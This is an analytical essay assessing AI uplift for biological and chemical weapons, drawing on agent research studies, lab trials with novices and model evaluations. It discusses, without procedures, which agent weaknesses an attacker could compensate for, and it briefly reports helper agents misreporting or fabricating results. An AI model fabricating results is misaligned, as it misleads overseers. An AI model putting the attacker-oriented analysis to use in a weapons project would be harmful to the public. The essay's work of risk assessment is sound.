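Most office tasks are shorter than a serious plot. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on something longer. They gave each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, the central question of a machine-learning paper that was not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table has drifted from the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and access to specialised chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if for a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6.

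The agents handled practical problems very well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and got past every technical barrier except one software bug. Before the study, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't fix. Helper agents misreported or made up a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time.

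The agents lacked judgement about the project as a whole. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests, and then argued that no approach could work, with 110 hours left. Each agent could also send its drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted a paper and raised many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over.

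They also managed their resources poorly. Both left more than half of their money for model use unspent, and both exceeded the page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent instead spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and still produced no new contribution.

"Persistence" therefore seems to be at least two abilities in these systems. An agent can keep working on a crashing machine all night and still abandon a promising hypothesis after one weak test. Error detection also seems to be at least two abilities, since the agents caught false results but didn't notice that their whole approach was failing. The evidence poorly fits the sign reading's assumption that an AI either has persistence and error detection or lacks them.

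*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a similar set-up but a project that required no discovery. An agent built a simple iPhone app and got it published in Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable human intervention, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The result counts against the sceptic's view because the agent completed a project with many steps and real obstacles, although agents built in much the same way fail at research. The evidence is limited, however, because thousands of people publish simple apps and instructions are widely available.

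The research study has limits too. It covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and the graders had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to deliver a paper, which may have pushed them towards writing up a failure. The core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they say openly, and the models are no longer the strongest. But newer models have shown similar weaknesses at Epoch. In another Epoch test, agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a training method that humans had recently devised, as Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

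### Which weaknesses would stop a harmful project

These studies found real weaknesses, but not all of them would matter to someone trying to cause harm with a known method. Some would also disappear if the model had a little help.

| Weakness | Effect on a project with a known method | What could make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing existing ideas | Little or none | Nothing needed |
| Settling for the first attempt | Serious if an early step goes wrong | Software that makes the model try again, if something shows which attempt worked |
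| Mistaking its own error for a finding | Serious, since later steps build on the error | A clear result at each step, or an expert partner |
| Preferring its own output to better work | Moderate | A person or an automatic score that chooses between versions |
| Giving up on a good approach, or staying with a bad one | Smaller than in research, but still serious | A partner who orders a fresh start |
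| Losing track of time, money or instructions | Moderate | A simple timetable, or an attentive novice |

Giving up too early is less of a problem with a known method because somebody has already made it work. A researcher who gets a null result when testing a new idea has to decide whether the idea is false or the experiment was bad, and the agents in the research study repeatedly concluded too quickly that the idea was false. If someone repeats a documented procedure and it fails, the mistake is theirs, and the right response is to look for it.

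Retrying failed steps can greatly raise the chance that a long project succeeds. If a project has 20 steps and each goes right 95% of the time, the chance that all 20 go right is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. If the model can notice a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time, and the chance for the whole project rises to about 95%. This calculation assumes that the model notices the failure and that the second attempt is independent of the first. Different agents in the research study made very similar mistakes, so a second attempt may repeat the first one's error.

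A human partner can supply both of these, up to a point. Even a novice can see that the model has stopped halfway, remind it of its instructions, or insist that it take a bad review seriously and start again. The reviews in the research study already contained many of the experts' objections, so a partner might not have needed any expertise to act on them. (Both papers deserved rejection, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer could recognise a good one.) But a novice can't help with an error that only someone with years of training would notice. Anthropic cited this kind of error when it explained why Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce experts, and experts who marked models' biological plans have looked for it too.

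The view that failure to discover reveals other missing abilities is therefore most convincing for a narrow class of projects, where failed steps are hard to notice and the people doing the work couldn't notice them either. An expert partner would make up for what the model lacks, but an expert needs the model less. For everyone else, the outcome depends on how quickly and clearly their mistakes become apparent.

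### Tasks that give a clear result

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe the same divide across AI as a whole, with a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success anyone can easily verify and on open-ended ones. They argue that most attempts to measure whether AI could automate AI research use verifiable tasks, and so may overstate progress. Their essay announces a new non-profit, STABL, and they plan to repeat the research study regularly with better models.

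This position is more careful than the discovery test because it predicts where AI will do badly instead of ruling out that AI can do anything important. Despite the chasm, Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks.

The chasm is also little reason to worry less about harms on its verifiable side. Someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out within seconds whether the attempt worked. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from fixes that had not yet reached users. A model's tendency to settle for its first attempt matters much less to its operator when the target's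 response shows whether each attempt worked.

Other harms are closer to open-ended research. Someone who grows a pathogen may wait weeks for an ambiguous result, and can't safely find out how it would spread among people. A group that wants to seize power can't practice the real thing. Secrecy makes matters worse for the attacker, since every failed attempt risks detection. In such cases, poor judgement about a whole project could stop a plot that needed no discovery, as the sign reading claims. But the plot would fail because of the poor judgement, so it would be better to measure judgement directly than to infer it from a shortage of discoveries.

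Researchers could test this directly by giving a model that still fails on unpublished questions a harmless project structured like a dangerous one. The project should use only published methods, last for months, include physical work by a novice, and give few clear signs of success before the end. The researchers could plant some faults, such as a mislabelled ingredient or an instrument that reads slightly high. If the model completed the project successfully while its research papers still scored 1 or 2 out of 6, then failure to discover would not be a sign that a model lacks the abilities needed for that kind of work. If model after model failed at such projects until it also began to produce good research, the sceptic would have a real case for treating discovery as a warning sign.

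## Biological and chemical weapons that already exist

Several governments made biological and chemical weapons during the twentieth century, and the science behind them is now old. Very few groups outside governments have tried to copy these weapons, which is a large part of why attacks are rare. Those that did try mostly failed or killed far fewer people than they hoped to, but not because they needed a new scientific discovery.

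### The Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Soon after signing the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people. The programme did produce weapons, and at least 66 people died when anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979. But the programme made slow progress for its size.

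In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the knowledge that mattered most in bioweapons programs was tacit. Particular people and teams held it, and it was hard to transfer. When the Soviet authorities moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant in Kazakhstan, the staff there needed years to make it work, even though they had the written procedures and help from experienced colleagues.

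She puts as much weight on management. Soviet security rules kept institutes from discussing their work, so one team might struggle with a problem that another had already solved. Any group that hides from the authorities has the same difficulty, because it can't ask for advice without giving itself away.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, had thousands of members, a great deal of money and a number of science graduates. In the early 1990s it tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without killing anyone. The anthrax it sprayed over part of Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain. A trained chemist in the group also made sarin, which members used to kill eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Thousands more needed medical care. But the plant Aum built to make sarin in bulk never worked as intended,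 and the subway attackers used an impure batch made in a hurry.

Aum's sarin attacks needed no new discovery, but for practical reasons they fell far short of severe harm as defined in OpenAI's framework. The anthrax failure is harder to interpret. A knowledgeable adviser might have told Aum that its strain was harmless, and a language model could give that kind of help. But the adviser could not have fixed a badly run organisation whose leaders valued loyalty above competence.

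Both cases are also old, and neither group could watch a video of a laboratory technique or ask an AI model why an experiment had failed. The Soviet programme was meant to produce weapons that an army could store and rely on, while a terrorist might settle for much less.

### How hard the skills are to learn

People use "tacit knowledge" for everything from handling a pipette to sensing why an experiment has failed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argued that grouping these skills together makes the barrier look higher than it is. They ranked the skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without. Running a whole procedure on time, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions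 takes months to years. Diagnosing a failure that nobody has documented takes years. This last skill is expert judgement, which they accept is a real obstacle for a novice.

American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students, some still at school, enter the iGEM competition in biological engineering each year. These figures have been cited as evidence that the basic skills are within reach. They show that the skills are common, but they are weaker evidence of what people can do alone, because most of those students had a teacher to help them.

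Jia and colleagues also think that the simplest route to harm needs only basic skills. This claim is hard to judge publicly because a convincing demonstration would itself be dangerous. Aum's case gives some reason to doubt it, because the group's leading biologist had been a graduate student at Kyoto University and presumably already had those skills.

How much AI can help someone acquire a skill depends more on whether text can convey the skill than on how long it takes to learn. Jia and colleagues use an existing division of tacit knowledge into three kinds, and AI should help with them to very different degrees. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, or has written down somewhere obscure. A model trained on millions of papers and forum posts may well supply it. Somatic tacit knowledge is manual and visual skill, which text conveys badly.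 Communal tacit knowledge is held by a team whose members know how to work together, and secrecy damaged this kind in the Soviet case.

There is good evidence that models have a lot of the first kind. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

### Multiplying the steps

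Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson put the difficulty of an attack into a simple model in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020). They treat an attack as a risk chain, a series of steps that must all succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance of the whole attack is the product of the chances of its steps:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has five steps, and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is 0.5 to the power of 5, or 3.1%. The table shows how this chance changes if AI makes some steps easier, and if one step is much harder than the others. All the figures are invented.

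| Situation | Chance at each of the five steps | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal steps, no AI | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 3.1% |
| AI helps with two steps | 90%, 90%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 10.1% |
| One hard physical step, no AI | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50%, 5% | 0.3% |
| AI helps with two of the easier steps | 90%, 90%, 50%, 50%, 5% | 1.0% |
| AI makes all four easier steps certain | 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 5% | 5% |

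Help with two steps makes the attack 3.24 times as likely (1.8 × 1.8), whether or not there is a hard step elsewhere. But the hard step keeps the total chance from rising above 5%, even with perfect advice on everything else, although 5% is still 16 times the original chance. So two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about how worried to be, if one looks at the ratio and the other at how often the attacker fails.

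The model leaves out a lot. Steps are rarely independent, since a clumsy person will be clumsy at several of them. Retrying a failed step also raises the maximum chance of success, as long as the failure doesn't injure anyone or attract the police. A novice who can't complete a step in a summer may manage it after two years of trying.

### Tests on paper

The first trials of AI uplift tested only planning and found little benefit. RAND, an American research institute, reported in 2024 on teams of three who spent up to seven weeks planning a biological attack. Experts judged the plans of teams with a language model to be no more workable than those of teams with only the internet, and most of the plans had serious flaws. In an OpenAI trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students, access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by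 0.25, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models tested are several generations old, so these results are less useful now.

A more recent trial found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues tested people without biological training on eight sets of computer-based problems. Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks, usually one each. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. Scale Labs, which took part in the study, adds that the models' refusals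 made little difference.

The multiplier of 4.16 sounds more impressive than the scores behind it, which the newsletter article *Novice Uplift?* gives as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. (The ratio of these scores is only 3.4, so 4.16 presumably comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tasks.) The novices with AI still got most answers wrong. They also did worse than the models alone, which means that some of the models' knowledge didn't make it into the novices' answers.

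Anthropic runs similar tests to judge whether a model reaches CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks that require planning a complicated process from beginning to end. Anthropic treats scores above 0.80 as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. This was no improvement on its predecessor, which scored 0.59. A test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks gave mixed results. Anthropic took the results as support for its view that the model may be past CB-1.

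Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, again did somewhat better in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the gains modest and thinks they are unlikely to have pushed the model past a dangerous threshold. He also doubts that this way of testing would give advance warning of a model that did cross it.

All these tests measure the steps in the chain that can be carried out in words. Models overtook the average expert on them some time ago. If knowledge were the main barrier, a novice with a model should by now do far better in a real laboratory than a novice without one.

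### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory ran one of the first trials to check this. Ten employees who had never worked in a laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, some with an AI reasoning model and some with only the internet. The results slightly favoured the group using AI, but ten people are too few to show much.

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest trial the same summer in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, came to a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind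 and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

The participants each worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus that doesn't cause disease, and measure an amount of RNA. The staff gave them a goal for each task and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions. They could try each task as often as they liked.

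The organisers had decided in advance to judge the trial mainly by how many people completed all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four of those with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) did so.

The group with AI did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences in the full sample was statistically significant. The largest difference was in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and that difference was significant. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people completed each step with AI than without, except for finishing the DNA task.

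They then combined the results of all tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. The organisers did this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

During the trial, participants who had AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those who didn't have it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

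### Why AI helped so little

AI may have helped considerably without the trial detecting it. The organisers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes in either group, Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They had a 73% chance of detecting an effect that tripled the odds. The organisers conclude in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives them some confidence that there was no large effect. That seems right, but the trial falls well short of proving that AI doesn't help novices.

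The models' mistakes also explain part of the result. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for the DNA task in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right components and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had suggested that many people knew what to do but couldn't do it, because 56 people in the AI group had requested the correct components and only 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had requested several sets of components and then used the wrong ones.

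The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 41% (12 out of 29), rather than 21% (12 out of 56). If good advice had led all 60 people who requested components to choose correctly, and they had then succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose well were probably also more careful in the lab. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift.

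The effect of the users' lack of skill is harder to separate from that of the models' weakness. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. But those who used AI more were no more likely to succeed with the cells, so more use alone doesn't seem to help. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. This problem has persisted in models released after 2025. When experts and non-experts tested Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model readily corrected its mistakes when somebody objected. People who didn't know how to object carried the errors forward.

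The remaining difficulty is the physical work. Of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task, 17 still failed. Bad advice about the plan can't explain those failures, though bad advice during the lab work might. The popularity of YouTube also suggests that people needed to see how to do things. Working scientists seem to have had a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

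Yet the trial also provides the best evidence that this barrier is lower than people thought. Keeping cells alive requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells look healthy, skills that scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. The organisers expected the task to be difficult, but more than half of the internet group managed it within eight weeks, with no mentor and no AI.

All four explanations are probably partly true, but they have different implications for the future. The shortage of successes is a fault of the trial and isn't evidence about AI. Better models should make fewer errors in their advice, and seem to do so already. Physical skill will improve only as fast as people practise, unless they can have robots or someone they hire do the work. So the null result from 2025 is weak evidence about a novice using a model from late 2026, and it would be a mistake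 to assume either that the result still holds or that the gap has closed.

The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't need to find materials, hide what they were doing or join the tasks into a single project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't choose what to make, whereas a real attacker could take longer and choose something easier.

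### What would be left for discovery to do

Nobody in these cases failed for lack of a new scientific idea. The tasks in the Active Site trial are routine for trained biologists. For known weapons, the discovery requirement is defensible only on the sign reading, according to which a model that can't make discoveries also can't guide someone through months of setbacks.

A recent benchmark somewhat supports that reading. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics, up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. Each agent made its own choice, and graders compared it with the laboratory's, using 20 to 22 criteria per task. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

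The scores probably understate the agents' ability a little, because tasks that a model found trivial were reworked, and an agent with a sensible idea of its own would lose marks for not choosing what the laboratory chose. A one-sentence hint showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge but apparently lacked a sense of which fact mattered. That weakness matters less with a documented procedure, but when something goes wrong, a novice is unlikely to know what hint to give.

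### Whether experts matter more

One objection to this whole line of research is that novices are the wrong people to study. Someone who already has the physical skills needs AI only for the parts of a project outside their own field, and can tell when its answers are nonsense. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI eventually concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army laboratory who had worked on anthrax for years. A later review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this.

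Sandberg and Nelson's model shows why a few capable people can matter more than many incapable ones. Suppose that 10,000 amateurs try an attack with five steps, each with a 10% chance at every step. On average, 0.1 of them will succeed. If 100 trained people try, each with a 60% chance at every step, about eight will succeed. (Fortunately, far fewer people than this want to try. The large numbers only make the arithmetic easier to follow.)

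If AI triples the amateurs' chance at every step to 30%, their expected successes rise from 0.1 to about 24. If it raises the trained people's chance from 60% to 80%, theirs rise from about eight to about 33. The two groups add almost the same number of attacks, even though AI multiplied each amateur's chance of success by far more. If one physical step stays at 10% for the amateurs, their total falls to about eight. A trial with novices could therefore find an enormous effect or none, and neither result would show how much the total risk had changed.

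Some evidence suggests that experts do gain more. In OpenAI's early trial, the biologists' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students'. Anthropic found in 2025 that biologists with PhDs did nearly twice as well on a virus-related planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a similar trial of Mythos Preview, the scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, although no plan would have worked as written. The experts who examined Mythos 5.1 were less impressed. The biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

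All of these are tests on paper, so they don't show whether good plans lead to good laboratory work, a weakness that the Active Site trial exposed for novices. The gap between planning and laboratory work should be smaller for experts, because they have the skills that the novices lacked, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial that tests this.

Novices still matter because there are so many of them and nobody vets them or notices when they take up biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people would double if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift for novices. It makes sense that the likelihood would rise less than the uplift, because laboratory skill is only part of what an attack requires, and some of those outbreaks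 would be accidents or the work of people who never needed the help.

A laboratory trial with experts would be easier to interpret than the one with novices, since more of the participants would finish. If 40% of experts completed the work unaided, a trial would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With novices who succeed as rarely as Active Site's did, it would need about 300 in each group. But the expert trial would require 200 trained biologists to leave their jobs for weeks to do harmless work they mostly already know how to do, which may be why nobody has run it.

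## New biological and chemical agents

People often make new things without new ideas. Chemists register thousands of new substances every day, most of them variations on known ones, and few people would call each one a discovery. So although the discovery requirement should be most plausible for weapons that nobody has made before, whether it holds depends on how new the idea behind a weapon has to be, and on whether AI has to supply that idea or a person could.

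### What novelty would add to the danger

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) argues that a new agent could in principle do more damage than any known weapon or natural pandemic if it were engineered to do so. Vaccines, antidotes and diagnostic tests mostly target particular agents, so they might fail against a new one. Anthropic still considers the release of such a weapon very unlikely, because a well-resourced group would have to try to make it despite international treaties, succeed, and then let it out on purpose or by accident.

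Novelty also has drawbacks for an attacker. Natural diseases have spread through many hosts, and armies tested the old nerve agents for years, but nobody knows how a new agent will behave outside the laboratory. Most changes to a working virus make it less effective.

Past chemical attacks suggest that how people use an agent matters more than how new it is. The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed in the 1970s and 1980s, were new, but they belong to the same broad chemical family as sarin and act on the body in the same way. The best-known Novichok attack, an attempted assassination in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, led to one death. In 1988, Iraqi aircraft killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja with chemical agents that had been known for decades.

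Old diseases can also kill far more people than COVID-19 did. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. This counts against even the narrower claim that only the very largest catastrophes require discovery. Smallpox would probably do less harm today, but that is because a vaccine exists, not because anyone lacks new ideas.

### What AI has designed so far

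In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their software normally proposed molecules that might make safe medicines, but for an arms control conference they set it to propose toxic ones. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and many unknown molecules that it predicted would be even more poisonous.

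The experiment showed how easily someone can turn a helpful program to harmful use. But Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules, and predictions of toxicity are much less reliable for molecules unlike those the program learned from. A shortage of poisons has not held chemical attackers back either. Aum Shinrikyo had a good formula for sarin and still couldn't get its production plant to work. A new molecule might be missing from official lists of controlled substances, but that advantage is fairly small compared with the problems of production.

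In 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University went further by building what AI had designed. They used AI models trained on genomes to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. One contained a part from a distantly related phage that human engineers had tried and failed to transfer. All the designs were modeled on a single well-studied phage, and the team had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the models' training data.

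Other AI programs design new proteins, many of them binders, which attach to a chosen target as many medicines do. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer, and his laboratory has released AI tools that other scientists can use freely. Binding is only a first step, since a protein can attach to its target without doing anything useful or harmful. All these programs are specialised, but general-purpose models such as Claude can now design biological sequences too.

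The table places these results on the four-step scale of novelty, with Novichok added for comparison.

| Result | What was new | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Novichok agents (1970s and 1980s, designed by people) | Molecules in a known chemical family | Adaptation |
| Toxic molecules (2022) | The molecules, though not the program or the chemistry behind it | Adaptation |
| Bacteriophage genomes (2025) | Whole working genomes on the pattern of a natural one | Mostly adaptation, with at least one new combination |
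| AI-designed protein binders (2020s) | The proteins | Adaptation |

A specialist could argue for moving one or two of these cases up a step. Some of Urbina's molecules, for example, were quite unlike the drugs and pesticides in the training data. But none of the cases seems to involve a new principle. People came up with what was probably the most original idea, which was to treat a genome as a text that a language model can learn to write.

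A design program that is wrong 19 times out of 20 can still be very productive when each test is cheap and gives a clear result. If 16 phage designs in 300 work, and each succeeds or fails independently, a laboratory that builds 60 has a 96% chance of getting at least one that works. Phages are ideal for such testing because they either kill the bacteria in a dish or they don't. Someone making a human pathogen has no comparable test and would have to rely much more on judgement, which the models often lacked in Anthropic's tests.

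### Designing well without having original ideas

Anthropic uses automatic tasks, expert interviews and team exercises to test whether a model reaches CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. The automatic tasks measure how well a model can design biological sequences that have never existed. Anthropic considers a good result on these tasks necessary for crossing the threshold, but far from sufficient.

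Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the main test, which comes from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The model receives sequences of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, and a score for each from an experiment that Dyno doesn't identify. It has to work out what makes a sequence score well, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones that score as highly as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for biologists who use machine learning. They were told to spend no more than two to three hours on it, and the model had two hours of computing.

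Anthropic set two thresholds in advance, the 75th percentile of the human scores and the best human score. Averaged over eight attempts, Mythos 5.1 passed the lower threshold in both prediction and design. It also beat the 90th percentile in prediction, and one attempt beat the best human score. When it had up to 24 hours and could read reports of an older model's attempts, it improved on every measure. In a second task, it predicted which of 1,000 altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly. Using only general knowledge, it did better than a simple use of a specialised protein model.

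In the same document, Anthropic lists weak ideation first among the reasons the model does not reach CB-2. The two findings are compatible, because designing a new sequence to meet a given goal is mostly skilled adaptation. Someone else has already chosen the goal, supplied the data and decided how to score the answers. This is the best evidence that AI can make a new biological design at an expert level without having an original idea, at least when the problem is already well defined.

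An older test shows how hard it is to measure originality. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on a set of questions about creative engineering of harmless organisms, on which people with PhDs averaged 0.14. Yet experts who spent two days discussing weapons design with the model found that it could not consistently produce insights beyond the published literature. One of these measurements must be a poor guide to creativity, probably the set of questions, because a question with a marking scheme usually has an answer that somebody already knows.

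### What the experts found

Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with help from Mythos 5.1 and then rated it. The highest score for uplift, 4 out of 4, means that the model offers rare and crucial insights like those of a world-leading expert. No expert has yet given any model that score, and the biologists' median for Mythos 5.1 was 2. Biologists who had also tested the previous model, Mythos 5, thought the new one was no better or slightly worse. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* nevertheless assumes that the newer model is more capable in every dangerous respect. This may be right, because a handful of reviewers can easily miss a small improvement.

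Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a new or enhanced agent. The model did much of the design work and flagged problems with their weaker ideas. But graders rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory work and logistics. The fellows said they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers.

Anthropic gave the following reasons for its verdict:

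- *Weak ideation.* The model reliably recombined and extended published work but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It tended to return to the same design whatever they asked.
- *Poor strategic judgement.* It accepted the user's way of seeing a problem, so weak questions led to weak answers. It also failed to notice how errors would add up over a long programme.
- *Poor calibration.* Some figures for yields and doses turned out to be guesses, and some plans ignored limits on space and staff that the users had given.
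- *Misread sources.* It almost never invented a reference, but it sometimes misreported what a real one had found, which only someone who knew the field would notice.

Better software and more careful questions reduced some of these problems, but the models still lacked ideas even when testers persisted. This supports the view that originality is a separate ability that these models lack in biology.

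The team exercises are harder to interpret. In June, Anthropic described how six biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, spent 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams, using Mythos 5, beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

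Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It called the exercise the strongest single sign of CB-2 capabilities, but six teams is a very small sample. If the two groups were equally good, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Every team also used the model, so it is unknown how far ahead the specialists would have been without it.

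With Mythos 5.1, specialists did slightly better than non-specialists, but graders still could not reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best non-specialist team received the highest score for innovation. The model did not mention a trade-off between resistance genes, but specialists noticed it. A model that rarely has new ideas can still help people who do, by teaching them enough about an unfamiliar field to work in it. A hostile team would also include people who could supply new ideas, so a model might be dangerous without making novel discoveries itself.

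The exercise for Mythos 5.2 in November used two new scenarios, one involving phages and the other rare-earth elements. In the results, which Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. (The 72.5 days from June were for a different problem, so the figures don't show a decline.) Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. These savings are large, but the plans might not work. No report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of phage experts.

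The November results also show the weakness in ideas more precisely than before. Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work, and Anthropic calls it "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". This would be a serious fault in a scientist, who has to choose which ideas to pursue, but it might do less damage to a weapons project. Novichok was also a variation on existing work, in this case sarin, and its makers didn't need to judge its originality correctly.

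### From a novel weapon to a missing expert

Anthropic reworded CB-2 between the February risk report and the June system card. The February version covered moderately resourced groups, such as expert-backed teams, and novel weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The June version concerns whether a model could replace the scarce experts whose absence is currently the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic defines the expert's job to include testing, formulating and spreading the agent as well as designing it.

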